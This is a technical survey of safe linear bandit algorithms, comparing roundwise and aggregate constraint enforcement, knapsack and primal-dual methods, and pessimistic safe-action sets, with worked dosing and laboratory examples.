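# Safe linear bandits: constraints on every round, constraints on the total, and whether the linear program is feasible

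## Linear programs with unknown constraints: the setting and the basic tools

A linear program is the problem of choosing a vector x from a set X to maximise a linear reward θ·x subject to linear constraints Ax ≤ α. The vector θ gives the reward per unit of each coordinate of x, each row of the matrix A describes one constraint, and α lists the limits. If θ and A are known, standard software can solve the problem. In a safe linear bandit, the learner (an algorithm) is given X and α but not θ or A. It can learn about them only by trying one action x per round and observing noisy results.

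Researchers disagree about what it means to respect the constraints while still learning them, and about what the learner may assume before the first round.

Suppose a clinic is testing mixtures of d compounds. An action x lists the dose of each compound, and X contains the mixtures that fixed dosing limits allow. The mean benefit to a patient is θ·x, and (Ax)_i is the mean level of side effect i, which must not exceed α_i. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a kidney function score from a blood test. In crowd work, x divides tasks among workers, the reward is the amount of work done, and mean quality must be at least a set minimum. Multiplying both sides of that constraint by −1 gives it the same form as the limits on side effects.

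In round t the learner picks x_t from X and receives

r_t = θ·x_t + noise,  s_t = Ax_t + noise,

where s_t holds one reading for each of the m constraints. The clinic sees how this patient did on this mixture and gets no direct reading for any other mixture.

The limits apply to the means Ax_t, so one patient's bad reading is not in itself a violation. Limits on means also cover yes-or-no harms. As Zhang, Wu and Lin (2026) point out in *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits*, if a reading is 1 when the side effect occurs and 0 otherwise, its mean is the probability of the side effect. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) measures violation on expected values for a technical reason. If every noisy reading above its limit counted and readings below it did not offset them, even the best strategy, played in every round, would show violation growing in proportion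 to T, the number of rounds.

Throughout, the vector θ, the rows of A and all actions have length at most 1. The noise has mean zero given the past, and its tails are no heavier than those of a standard normal variable. Other bounds would rescale the results without changing how they grow with T.

### Regret and violation

Let x* be the best feasible action, and write [z]₊ for z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With every sum running over rounds t = 1 to T, the four measures are:

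- Regret: R_T = Σ θ·(x* − x_t)
- Roundwise regret: E_T = Σ [θ·(x* − x_t)]₊
- Aggregate violation: A_T = max_i Σ (Ax_t − α)_i
- Roundwise violation: S_T = Σ [max_i (Ax_t − α)_i]₊

R_T and A_T sum signed amounts, so a good round can offset a bad one, while E_T and S_T sum only the bad part of each round.

It follows that R_T ≤ E_T and A_T ≤ S_T, so an upper bound on a roundwise measure also bounds its aggregate counterpart, but the converse does not hold. Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama (2024) use the roundwise pair in *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* and note that E_T and S_T both stay small only if the learner plays nearly safe and nearly optimal actions in most rounds. An action with more reward than x* must be infeasible, so it adds to S_T and leaves E_T unchanged. Playing a feasible action with less reward than x* increases only E_T.

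Definitions of aggregate violation vary slightly. Here, A_T is found by adding up each constraint's violation over all rounds and taking the largest total. Gangrade and colleagues instead take the worst violation in each round and then add over rounds, which gives a number at least as large as A_T.

Hard enforcement requires that S_T = 0 with high probability, meaning that no round violates a constraint. Soft enforcement requires only that S_T grow more slowly than T, so that the average violation per round goes to zero.

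### Three starting assumptions

For a feasible action x, the safety margin M(x) = min_i (α − Ax)_i is the slack on its tightest constraint. The signal level Γ is the best worst-case slack that any action in X achieves:

Γ = max over x in X of min_i (α − Ax)_i.

It is negative exactly when no action is feasible (X being closed and bounded).

The weakest assumption is that a feasible action exists, Γ ≥ 0. Without it there is no x*, and regret has no meaning.

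Slater's condition, Γ > 0, is stronger than feasibility. It requires some action to satisfy every constraint with slack, though the learner need not know which action. A program can be feasible and still fail this condition if every feasible action meets some constraint with equality, as when two constraints together force a pair of drugs into an exact ratio.

Under the strongest assumption, the learner knows before round 1 a particular action x_s with M(x_s) > 0, called the known safe action. In the clinic, this would be a mixture whose side effects the doctors already trust to be below every limit. The existence of such an action proves that Slater's condition holds, but its margin M(x_s) can be far smaller than Γ. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) distinguishes these two margins in a related multi-step problem, where each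 action also changes the learner's next state.

Authors differ on how much the learner knows about the safe action. Zuo and Stradi also give the learner upper bounds on the action's costs, which guarantee a margin. Zhang and colleagues give only the action, so the learner has to estimate the margin from readings. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) sorts the main methods by whether they need feasibility, Slater's condition or a known safe action.

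### Estimation and the noise scale

Nearly every algorithm in this literature estimates θ and A by regularised least squares. At the start of round t, the estimate θ̂_t is the vector θ̃ that minimises

Σ_{s<t} (θ̃·x_s − r_s)² + ‖θ̃‖².

The final term keeps the answer unique while the actions played so far do not yet span all d directions. The solution is

θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ_{s<t} r_s x_s,  where V_t = I + Σ_{s<t} x_s x_sᵀ.

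The same formula estimates each row of A, with that constraint's readings in place of the rewards. The matrix V_t depends only on the actions, so all m + 1 regressions use the same one.

How far off can these estimates be? Textbook error bars for regression assume that someone fixed the actions in advance, whereas a bandit learner chooses each action in the light of earlier noise. Several early papers made mistakes by overlooking this, according to Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. Their remedy is an inequality for the accumulated noise Σ η_s x_s, where η_s is the noise in round s. It measures the size of that sum relative to V_t itself, and it holds for all rounds simultaneously, however the learner picks its actions. A confidence set follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round, the true θ satisfies

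√((θ − θ̂_t)ᵀ V_t (θ − θ̂_t)) ≤ ω_t,  ω_t = 1 + √(2 log((m + 1)·√(det V_t) / δ)),

and so does each row of A around its own estimate. The leading 1 pays for the bias that the regularising term introduces, and the factor m + 1 spreads the error probability over the m + 1 unknown vectors. (Some later papers on safe bandits print 1/2 where the original theorem has the 2 under the root. This changes constants and nothing else.) Geometrically, the vectors that pass the test form an ellipsoid, thin in directions the learner has tried often and wide in the others.

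What an algorithm needs in practice is the error at a particular action. The noise scale gives it:

ρ_t(x) = 2ω_t √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x).

If the confidence sets contain the true parameters, then every θ̃ in the set satisfies |θ̃·x − θ·x| ≤ ρ_t(x), and the same bound holds for every constraint. Both θ̃ and θ lie within ω_t of the estimate, so they lie within 2ω_t of each other, and the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

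If the learner has played only one unit-length action, n times, the square root in ρ_t is 1/√(n + 1) at that action, so it shrinks at the usual rate for the error of an average. At any unit vector perpendicular to that action, the square root is still 1, because the n rounds gave no information about that direction.

### Why regret grows like √T

A learner that keeps trying new directions keeps meeting large noise scales, and one might fear that in many dimensions this goes on for a long time. The elliptical potential lemma limits how long. Let q_t = x_tᵀ V_t⁻¹ x_t, a number between 0 and 1. Adding round t's action to the matrix multiplies its determinant by exactly 1 + q_t, so after T rounds the determinant is the product of all these factors. But the actions have length at most 1, which caps the determinant at (1 + T/d)^d. Taking logarithms, and using q ≤ (3/2) log(1 + q) on the interval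 from 0 to 1, gives

Σ q_t ≤ (3/2) d log(1 + T/d).

Each surprising action uses up part of a budget that grows only logarithmically in T.

Since ρ_t(x_t)² = 4ω_t² q_t, and ω_T² is of order d log T plus a term in log(m/δ), the squared noise scales of the played actions sum to about d² log² T. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the noise scales themselves sum to at most √T times the square root of that sum, which is d√T up to logarithmic factors. The number of constraints enters only through a logarithm. The dependence on T is about the best possible for arbitrary sequences of actions. In *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited*, Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori (2020) cite a matching lower bound of order √(T log T) in one dimension for the sum of the √q_t.

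In an ordinary linear bandit, where the learner knows the feasible set and only θ is missing, this settles the regret almost at once. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues analyse a learner that picks the action x_t and the plausible parameter θ̃_t jointly, so as to make θ̃_t·x_t as large as possible. The true θ and the best action x* were among the available pairs, hence

θ·x* ≤ θ̃_t·x_t ≤ θ·x_t + ρ_t(x_t).

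So the regret in round t is at most ρ_t(x_t), and the total regret is at most about d√T. This way of choosing actions is called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". An optimistic learner has large regret in a round only if it badly misjudged the action it played, and it learns a lot from playing that action.

No algorithm does much better than this in the worst case. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Linear Bandits on Ellipsoids*, proved that when the action set is an ellipsoid and T is large, every algorithm has regret of order d√T on some problem.

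The bound on the squares gives a tighter regret bound when there is a gap. Suppose the feasible set is a known polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. An optimistic learner then plays only corners, and the reward at every suboptimal corner is below the best by at least some gap Δ > 0. Regret arises only in rounds where ρ_t(x_t) ≥ Δ, and in those rounds ρ_t(x_t) ≤ ρ_t(x_t)²/Δ. Summing gives regret of order d² log² T / Δ, far below √T for large T. This argument requires a fixed set of corners, but when A is unknown the learner does not know where the corners are.

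### A running example

The smallest case that shows the difficulty has one dimension and one constraint: maximise x over 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, subject to ax ≤ 1/4. Gangrade and colleagues use a family that includes this problem for a lower bound. The learner knows that the reward is x but does not know that a = 1/2.

The best action is x* = 1/2, which meets the constraint with equality. Action 0 has the largest safety margin, 1/4, so Γ = 1/4 and Slater's condition holds. If the learner is told that action 0 is safe, the assumption of a known safe action holds too. If X were the interval from 0.6 to 1, Γ would be −0.05 and no action would be feasible.

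One round of a given action changes the four measures as follows. With a single constraint, A_T is simply a running sum.

| Action x | R_T | E_T | A_T | S_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

A learner that stays at action 0 also learns nothing about a, because the constraint reading there is a·0 plus noise. Larger actions narrow the confidence interval for a by increasing V_t = 1 + Σ x_s², but the interval narrows slowly if the noise is large. With noise of standard deviation 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for ω_t implies that the learner must play x = 1/2 for roughly 8,800 rounds before the interval shrinks to 0.1 on either side of the estimate.

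Suppose the learner knows only that a lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The noise scale at action x is then 0.2x, the full width of the interval times x. Every action up to 0.25/0.6 ≈ 0.417 meets the limit for every a in this interval, and no action above 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 can meet it. The best action, 1/2, lies between these values, where the learner cannot yet tell whether an action is safe.

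## The case for limiting total violation over all rounds

The main argument for aggregate constraints is that many real limits are limits on sums. Aggregate constraints also make learning easier, because the learner can try an action that it cannot yet judge and make up for any excess later.

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) describes a shop with B identical items to sell to T customers, who arrive one at a time. The stock limits only total sales, so it doesn't require a roundwise constraint, which would hold expected sales to each customer at B/T or less. The same is true of an advertiser's budget or a trial's supply of a drug. Service levels are often averages, as when a call centre promises to answer 90% of a month's calls within a minute but doesn't guarantee this for any particular call. The argument is weaker for side effects, since one patient's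 low reading doesn't help another patient whose reading was high.

### Bandits with knapsacks

In the model of Badanidiyuru and colleagues, the learner chooses one of d options in each round. It then sees the reward and how much of each of m resources the option used, all as numbers between 0 and 1. Each resource has a budget, and rescaling the units makes every budget equal to B. The process stops when the total use of some resource exceeds its budget, or after T rounds. One option is the null action, which earns nothing and uses nothing except time, so the learner can always skip a round.

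Under the stopping rule, no total can exceed its budget by more than one round's use. But a learner that runs out early earns nothing in the remaining rounds, so using the budget too quickly adds to regret instead of violation.

The best strategy in an ordinary bandit problem repeats the best option, but with budgets it may have to combine options. Suppose a laboratory has 100 samples and 50 hours on a scanner. A full scan takes an hour and gives a useful result for 40% of samples, while a quick scan takes 0.2 hours and does so for 20%. Full scans alone use up the 50 hours after 50 samples and give 20 useful results on average. Quick scans of all 100 samples also give 20. Scanning 37.5% of the samples fully and the rest quickly uses exactly 50 hours and gives 27.5 on average. The advantage can be much larger, as in an example from Badanidiyuru and colleagues with m options, each of which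 earns 1 and uses one unit of its own resource. Rotating through them earns m times as much as any single option.

The best combination solves a linear program. The vector x lists the probabilities of the learner picking each option, θ holds the mean rewards, and A holds the mean use of each resource. The program maximises θ·x over x in X, the set of all probability vectors, subject to Ax ≤ α, where every α_i equals B/T. For the laboratory, with the null action as the third option, θ = (0.4, 0.2, 0), A = (1, 0.2, 0) and α = 0.5.

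The benchmark, OPT, is T times the value of this program. No strategy has a higher expected total reward, even one that uses full knowledge of the distributions and adapts to the remaining budgets. This is because, if the null action fills any leftover rounds, dividing the expected number of times the strategy picks each option by T gives a probability vector that meets the constraints and has the same average reward. The best adaptive strategy is probably too hard to compute, so the linear program is also the more practical benchmark.

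Up to logarithmic factors, Badanidiyuru and colleagues achieve regret of

√(d·OPT) + OPT·√(d/B),

and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case. If the budget is a fixed share of T, the rate is at most √(dT). Their lower bound uses a problem in which every option earns 1 and one option uses slightly less of a single resource than the others. The learner's only task is to find that option, so ignorance of the constraints is enough to cause regret of this size. They state the bound in terms of B because T can mislead. A shop with few items can never earn more than B, and a regret bound above B would tell its owner nothing.

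### Optimism about rewards and consumption

Agrawal and Devanur (2014), in *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, extended optimism from rewards to constraints. Their learner assumes the highest rewards and the lowest resource use that fit the data, and solves the linear program on those assumptions. With the confidence sets for linear bandits, a round goes as follows:

1. Compute the estimates θ̂_t and Â_t and the noise scale ρ_t from the data so far.
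2. Find the x in X that maximises θ̂_t·x + ½ρ_t(x), subject to (Â_t x)_i − ½ρ_t(x) ≤ α_i for every constraint i.
3. Play x, or, if x is a list of probabilities, draw an option from it. Record the readings.

While the confidence sets contain the true parameters, the best feasible action x* passes the test in step 2, because its true use is at least as high as the optimistic figure. The argument for ordinary linear bandits then covers the constraints as well as the reward:

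θ·x* − θ·x_t ≤ ρ_t(x_t)  and  (Ax_t − α)_i ≤ ρ_t(x_t) for every i.

The noise scales sum to about d√T, which bounds both the regret and the aggregate violation A_T. In the running example, the learner uses 0.4, the lowest plausible value of a, and plays 0.625. This action violates the constraint by 0.0625, half of its noise scale.

This method assumes only that a feasible action exists. It needs no slack and no known safe action. If no x passes the test, the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. While the confidence sets are correct, every x can fail the test only if the program is infeasible.

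A violation of order d√T is too much when the budget is a hard limit. Agrawal and Devanur therefore plan for a budget of (1 − ε)B. In the knapsack problem ε is about √(d/B), up to logarithmic factors, and with high probability the overuse fits into the part held back. Because there is a null action, the learner can follow x* with probability 1 − ε and skip the round otherwise, which cuts the use of every resource by the fraction ε and gives up only ε·OPT in reward. The resulting regret matches the knapsack rate above. Without some way of scaling back like this, a smaller budget might leave no feasible action.

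### A price on each constraint

The optimistic method solves a linear program in every round. A cheaper approach puts a price λ_i ≥ 0 on each constraint and picks the action with the best reward net of those prices. If the learner knew θ and A, it would choose the x_t that maximises

θ·x − λ_t·Ax,

and then adjust each price by the rule

λ_{t+1,i} = [λ_{t,i} + κ(s_{t,i} − α_i)]₊,

where s_{t,i} is the constraint reading and κ > 0 is a step size. A price rises after a round above the limit and falls, though never below zero, after a round below it. The literature calls this approach "primal-dual": the actions are the variables of the original (primal) program, and the prices are the variables of its dual.

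In the laboratory example, suppose the step size is 0.6 and the penalty starts at zero. Suppose also that the laboratory already knows what each scan achieves, to isolate the effect of the penalty. At a penalty of λ per hour, a full scan scores 0.4 − λ and a quick scan scores 0.2 − 0.2λ.

| Round | Price | Score, full | Score, quick | Choice | Hours minus 0.5 | New price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
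| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | full | +0.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.14 | quick | −0.3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.176 | full | +0.5 | 0.42 |

In round 1 the price of scanner time is zero, so the laboratory does a full scan and exceeds its average allowance of half an hour. This raises the price, making a quick scan the better choice in round 2. The quick scan uses less than the allowance, which lowers the price enough for another full scan. In the long run, increases and decreases in the price must balance, which happens when 37.5% of the scans are full. This is the optimal combination, and the laboratory has found it without solving the linear program.

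The price also records overuse. After three rounds the laboratory is 0.7 hours over its allowance, and the price is 0.42, which is 0.6 times that excess. More generally, a price equals the step size κ times the excess since the price was last zero. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023) uses this identity in its analysis of budgets that can refill. The total excess over T rounds is therefore at most λ_{T+1}/κ. If κ is about 1/√T and the price stays below a constant, the total excess is at most of order √T.

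Why would the price stay below a constant? This is where slack comes in. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some action leaves slack Γ on every constraint. Measure use relative to the limits, so that an action's score is θ·x − λ_t·(Ax − α). The slack action then scores at least Γ times the sum of the prices. The chosen action scores at least as much, and its reward is at most 1, hence

λ_t·(Ax_t − α) ≤ 1 − Γ·Σ_i λ_{t,i}.

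Once the dual variables sum to more than 1/Γ, the right-hand side is negative. The learner then uses less than its limits allow, on an average weighted by the dual variables, and this brings the dual variables back down. In the knapsack problem, the null action provides slack of B/T for every resource except time.

The regret bound uses x* in the same way. Since x* is feasible, its score is at least θ·x*, so the regret in round t is at most −λ_t·(Ax_t − α). Squaring the update rule and summing over rounds shows that these terms total at most (κ/2)·Σ‖s_t − α‖², averaged over the noise. With a step size of 1/√T, this bound is of order √T for a fixed number of constraints. A learner that does not know θ and A uses optimistic estimates in the score, which adds at most (1 + Σ_i λ_{t,i})·ρ_t(x_t) to each round's regret. The total regret therefore grows like √T, with a factor of about d(1 + 1/Γ)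 from estimating θ and A.

Other price rules work too. Badanidiyuru and colleagues multiply prices instead of adding to them:

λ_{t+1,i} = λ_{t,i}·(1 + κ)^{u_{t,i}},  κ = √(log m / B),

where u_{t,i} is the optimistic (low) estimate of how much of resource i the chosen option uses. Their learner picks the option with the highest ratio of estimated reward to priced use. These prices never fall, but only their relative sizes affect the choice. The benefit of multiplying is that the number of resources enters the regret bound only through a logarithm.

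### Prices when the options change

Agrawal and Devanur (2015), in *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks*, combined prices with linear estimation for a problem in which the options differ from round to round. Each option has a vector of d features, such as the age and history of the patient who has just arrived. New vectors come from the same distribution in every round, and the learner sees them before it chooses. Mean reward and mean resource use are linear in the features. The benchmark is the best fixed rule for turning features into choice probabilities.

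The algorithm's prices sum to at most 1, and a factor Z converts them into units of reward. Z should be about OPT/B, the average reward per unit of budget. Returns to a larger budget diminish, so one more unit never adds more reward than that average. If Z is too low, the learner overspends. Setting it too high makes errors in estimating resource use more harmful than necessary.

Since the learner does not know OPT, it has to estimate it. It spends the first √T rounds on pure exploration, always playing the option with the largest noise scale, and then solves the linear program on the data it has collected. The final regret is

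(OPT/B + 1)·d√T

up to logarithmic factors. The number of options does not appear in it, which matters for a retailer with thousands of products. Earlier methods for general contextual problems relied on a subroutine that finds the best rule in a given class, and Agrawal and Devanur show that for linear rules this subroutine would have to solve an NP-hard problem.

The theorem's weakness is that it requires a large budget, B > d·T^(3/4), because exploration also uses resources. With five features and 10,000 rounds, the budget must exceed 5,000, half the maximum the learner could use. Agrawal and Devanur left smaller budgets as an open problem.

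### How slack removes the violation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, keep the dual variables but eliminate the violation. They require the running total to stay within its limit at every round τ, not only at the end. They assume Slater's condition for combinations of actions, and that the learner knows a lower bound g > 0 on the best worst-case slack. *Bandits with Anytime Knapsacks* (2025) also studies budgets that apply at every round.

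The idea is to aim for a limit slightly stricter than the real one. For each constraint the learner keeps a tally

Q_{t+1} = [Q_t + (s_t − α) + ε_t]₊

and sets the price at Q_t/V_t. With a single constraint, ε_t = √(6/t) and V_t = g·√(2t/3). The tally counts the tightening ε_t as though it were use, so the true excess after τ rounds is at most Q_{τ+1} minus the sum of the ε_t.

The tightening adds up to about 4.9√τ. As before, slack keeps the price bounded, so the expected tally is at most about 4V_τ/g, or 3.3√τ, plus a constant. Because 3.3 is less than 4.9, the expected total is at or below its limit from some round onwards.

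Slack also limits the reward lost to tightening. A learner that follows x* with probability 1 − ε/g, and the slack combination otherwise, leaves slack of at least ε on every constraint and loses at most ε/g in reward per round. With ε about 1/√τ, the total loss over τ rounds is about √τ/g, so regret still grows like √τ. If the program had no slack, any tightening would leave no feasible action.

The time the learner must wait before the theorem guarantees a total within the limit does not depend on T, but it can be very long. For one constraint and g = 1/4, the signal level in the running example, it is about 1.7 million rounds. The experiments suggest that this bound is far too pessimistic. Liu and colleagues used hospital data to simulate assigning patients to wards, with constraints on capacity, fairness and resources. They report no violation at the end of runs of 2,500 to 62,500 rounds,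 while regret rose from 24 to 107, slightly more slowly than √T. Their other experiment is less informative about constraints because all four actions are feasible, with average costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 and a limit of 0.5.

In the main theorem the learner sees the cost of each action before choosing, whereas in a safe linear bandit it sees costs only afterwards. When costs are linear in this setting, Liu and colleagues state regret of order d√τ/g + d⁴/g³, up to logarithmic factors, and no violation after about d²·log²T/g⁴ rounds. Here the waiting time does grow with T, though slowly.

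### What happens without a null action

Neither the null action nor the stopping rule works for a constraint that requires at least a certain total. The total starts below the target, so a learner that stopped at the first violation would never begin, and skipping a round brings the total no closer. *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) allows both upper limits and minimum targets. Its learner plays all T rounds, and the paper bounds both its regret and its violation.

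The price method can be set up as a repeated game in which one algorithm picks actions to raise the score and another picks prices to lower it. Any two algorithms with low regret in their own roles can be used. If the budgets are proportional to the number of rounds T and the learner knows a fixed margin g, regret and violation both grow like √T. Rescaling the budgets brings the violation to zero, and regret still grows like √T. If the learner knows only that a feasible solution exists, both rates worsen to T^(3/4).

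The worse rate comes from having to cap the penalties per unit of overuse without knowing how high they should go. With a cap of P, the learner loses at most P for each unit of overuse, so it may accept up to about T/P units in exchange for more reward. A higher cap reduces this overuse but amplifies estimation errors, which add up to about √T before they are multiplied by P. The best compromise is P = T^(1/4), which makes both terms T^(3/4). A learner that knows the margin g can avoid this tradeoff by capping the penalties at a multiple of 1/g, which is a constant.

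The methods therefore start from different information:

| Method | Why a feasible action exists | Slack the learner must know about | Excess over the limit after T rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badanidiyuru and colleagues | null action | null action's margin, B/T | at most one round's use |
| Agrawal and Devanur, optimistic program | assumption | none | about d√T |
| Agrawal and Devanur, changing options | null action | null action's margin, B/T | at most one round's use |
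| Slivkins and colleagues, margin known | assumption | size of the margin | about √T, or zero in a variant |
| Slivkins and colleagues, margin unknown | assumption | none | about T^(3/4) |
| Liu and colleagues | assumption | size of the margin | zero or below, after the waiting time |

The optimistic program needs only feasibility to achieve a √T rate, so limiting total violation does not in itself require slack. Slack allows simpler computation and makes it possible to remove the violation. The null action is also a known safe action, which is easy to overlook. Knapsack papers treat it as harmless because a shop can always decline to sell. A clinic that must treat every patient would need a trusted treatment instead. According to Liu and colleagues, a learner with a safe action could play it for a while to estimate the margin that their method needs.

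### Recent linear and contextual versions

Newer work on linear knapsacks has mostly changed how the learner explores and what it assumes about the data. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits*, replace optimism with random sampling. In each round, their learner combines the consumption of all resources at current prices, then draws one random value for the reward parameter and one for the combined consumption parameter. Drawing once for consumption, rather than once per resource, reduces computation and keeps their regret bound from growing exponentially with the number of resources. The bound matches that of Agrawal and Devanur's optimistic algorithm up to logarithmic factors, and the algorithm needs the same factor Z.

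Two other papers study problems with many features, of which only a few may matter. *High-dimensional Linear Bandits with Knapsacks* (2023) still assumes a null action. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) adds corrupted data. *Reoptimization Algorithms for Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) notes that regret can also grow much more slowly than √T, citing a 2015 result by Flajolet and Jaillet in which regret is logarithmic in T but includes a factor exponential in the number of resources.

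Almost all of these bounds assume that each round resembles the last, and budgets make that assumption hard to drop. Slivkins and colleagues describe a learner whose first T/2 rounds all offer medium rewards. The remaining rounds offer either all high rewards or all low ones, and the learner can't tell which in advance. It should save its budget if the later rewards are high and use it early if they are low, so whatever it does, its regret is proportional to T in one of the two cases. An ordinary contextual bandit doesn't have this problem because its current choices don't limit its later ones. Researchers have responded by guaranteeing only a fixed fraction of the optimum or by choosing a weaker benchmark. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) addresses the adversarial case using regression.

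### A floor under total reward

Conservative bandits place the limit on total reward. At every round, the learner's total reward so far must be at least (1 − c) times what a baseline policy would have earned, where c is a tolerance fixed in advance. In our notation, this is a single constraint whose row in A is −θ. A baseline that earns r per round is a known safe action with a margin of c·r.

Suppose a clinic's standard treatment has a mean benefit of 0.5 and the tolerance is 10%. The floor then rises by 0.45 per patient. Each patient on the standard treatment adds 0.05 to the clinic's surplus over the floor, so the clinic needs nine such patients to build enough surplus for one trial of a treatment that might do nothing.

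Deb and colleagues give a sampling algorithm for the linear version that stays above the floor with high probability. Its regret is of order √T times the smaller of d^(3/2) and d·√(log K), where K is the number of options, plus a term of order

d³·Δ_high / (c·r_low·(Δ_low + c·r_low)).

Here r_low is a lower bound on the baseline's reward, and Δ_low and Δ_high bound how far the baseline falls short of the best option. The extra term does not grow with T, but lowering the tolerance c from 10% to 1% makes it between 10 and 100 times as large. The increase is greatest when the baseline is close to the best option.

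## The case for never breaking a constraint, given a known safe action

Safe rounds cannot make up for some harms, such as a patient's side effects. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, give the example of a power company that manages its customers' demand to cut costs. Demand has to stay within the grid's operating limits in every round, because low demand at night does not undo an overload the evening before.

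Clinical trials are a standard motivation for bandit research, yet Villar, Bowden and Wason wrote in 2015 that nobody had used a bandit method in an actual trial. In *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2020) suggest that a guarantee for every patient could help change this, since it is unethical to prescribe a treatment that may make a patient worse.

A guarantee that the learner never breaks a constraint has to hold from round 1, when the learner has no observations. The learner therefore needs an action already known to be safe. Such an action is often available. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give the example of a company's current policy. A company that sends notifications through an app, for instance, already knows roughly how many customers its present schedule drives away.

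Sometimes the assumptions alone guarantee a safe action. Each row of A has length at most 1, so (Ax)_i is never more than the length of x. If every limit α_i is positive, all actions no longer than the smallest α_i are safe. In the running example, this covers every x up to 0.25. The zero action, if X contains it, has a margin equal to the smallest α_i. A minimum requirement, such as the quality floor in crowd work, has a negative α_i, so the zero action fails it and the safe action has to come from experience.

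The guarantee of never breaking a constraint is also limited. It covers mean readings, holds with probability at least 1 − δ, and depends on the linear model and the assumed bound on the noise. When it holds, every action played is feasible, so R_T and E_T are equal.

### The pessimistic set

Nearly all hard-enforcement methods decide what is safe in the same way. They keep a pessimistic set of actions that would be safe under every parameter in the confidence set:

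P_t = {x in X : (Â_t x)_i + ½ρ_t(x) ≤ α_i for every i}.

Agrawal and Devanur's optimistic test has a minus sign where this test has a plus. Every action in P_t is feasible as long as the confidence sets contain the true parameters.

In the running example with a between 0.4 and 0.6, P_t contains the actions up to about 0.417. Playing actions from the set improves the estimate of a, and a better estimate enlarges the set. Suppose the learner always plays the largest action in P_t, the noise has standard deviation 1, δ is 0.05, and the estimate of a stays at its true value of 1/2. The formula for ω_t then gives roughly these figures:

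| Round | Plausible values of a | Largest action in P_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,100 | up to 1 | 0.25 |
| 3,800 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.333 |
| 16,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.417 |
| 54,000 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.455 |

By round 54,000 the learner's regret is about 4,500, compared with 27,000 if it had stayed at action 0. The best action, 1/2, never enters the set, because it meets the constraint with equality and some plausible value of a is always slightly above 1/2. If the highest plausible value is 1/2 + e, the largest safe action is about 1/2 − e. Since e shrinks like 1/√t, regret grows like √T.

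With more than one dimension, this growth is no longer automatic. Suppose a clinic has two compounds and one side effect, with a limit of 0.25. It knows that the benefits per unit are 0.8 and 0.6, and that each unit of the second compound causes 0.5 units of the side effect. Each unit of the first causes 0.4, but the clinic knows only that the figure is at most 0.8. It can therefore be sure that a dose of the first compound is safe only up to 0.3125, which gives a benefit of 0.25. The second compound allows a dose of 0.5, with a benefit of 0.3. A learner that picks the best action in P_t gives only the second compound. It never learns that a dose of 0.625 of the first would be safe, with a benefit of 0.5, so it loses 0.2 in every round.

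Optimism about reward doesn't help here, because the clinic already knows the rewards. In an ordinary linear bandit, the proof that optimism works assumes the learner can choose x*. Under hard enforcement, x* is usually outside P_t, and the methods differ mainly in how they handle this.

### Exploring first

Amani and colleagues gave the first regret bound for a linear bandit with constraints of this kind. Their problem is slightly different from the standard one. There is a single constraint, its row is a known linear transformation of θ, and the learner gets no constraint readings, so it has to learn about safety from the rewards. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB (safe linear upper confidence bound), has two phases:

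1. For T′ rounds, play random actions from a seed set, which contains the actions that are safe for every parameter of the permitted length.
2. In each later round, compute P_t and play the action in it with the highest optimistic reward.

The first phase must make P_t a good approximation to the true feasible set. Amani and colleagues use the term "regret of safety" for the amount by which the optimistic reward of the chosen action can fall short of θ·x*. This amount depends on how well the learner has measured the direction of x*. The learner does not know that direction in advance, so it explores randomly to measure all directions. After T′ rounds of exploration, the noise scale in every direction and the regret of safety per round are both of order 1/√T′, up to logarithmic factors.

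The total regret is therefore about T′ + T/√T′, which is smallest when T′ is about T^(2/3), so it also grows like T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, this is 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

The regret bound improves to order √T if x* has a positive safety margin and the learner knows its size. The number of exploration rounds needed to bring x* into P_t permanently then grows only logarithmically with T. Since X is convex, an optimum with slack on the unknown constraint would still be optimal without that constraint. So whenever the constraint changes the optimum, x* has no margin and the T^(2/3) bound applies. Amani and colleagues also propose a variant that estimates the margin during exploration and stops exploring early if it can. It did better in their simulations, but they give no separate regret analysis for it.

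Khezeli and Bitar spread the exploration over the whole run. Their constraint is a floor b on reward, as in conservative bandits, but it applies to the mean reward of each round. The learner knows a baseline action with a mean reward of at least b₀, where b₀ > b. The baseline's safety margin is therefore at least b₀ − b, which they call an exploration budget.

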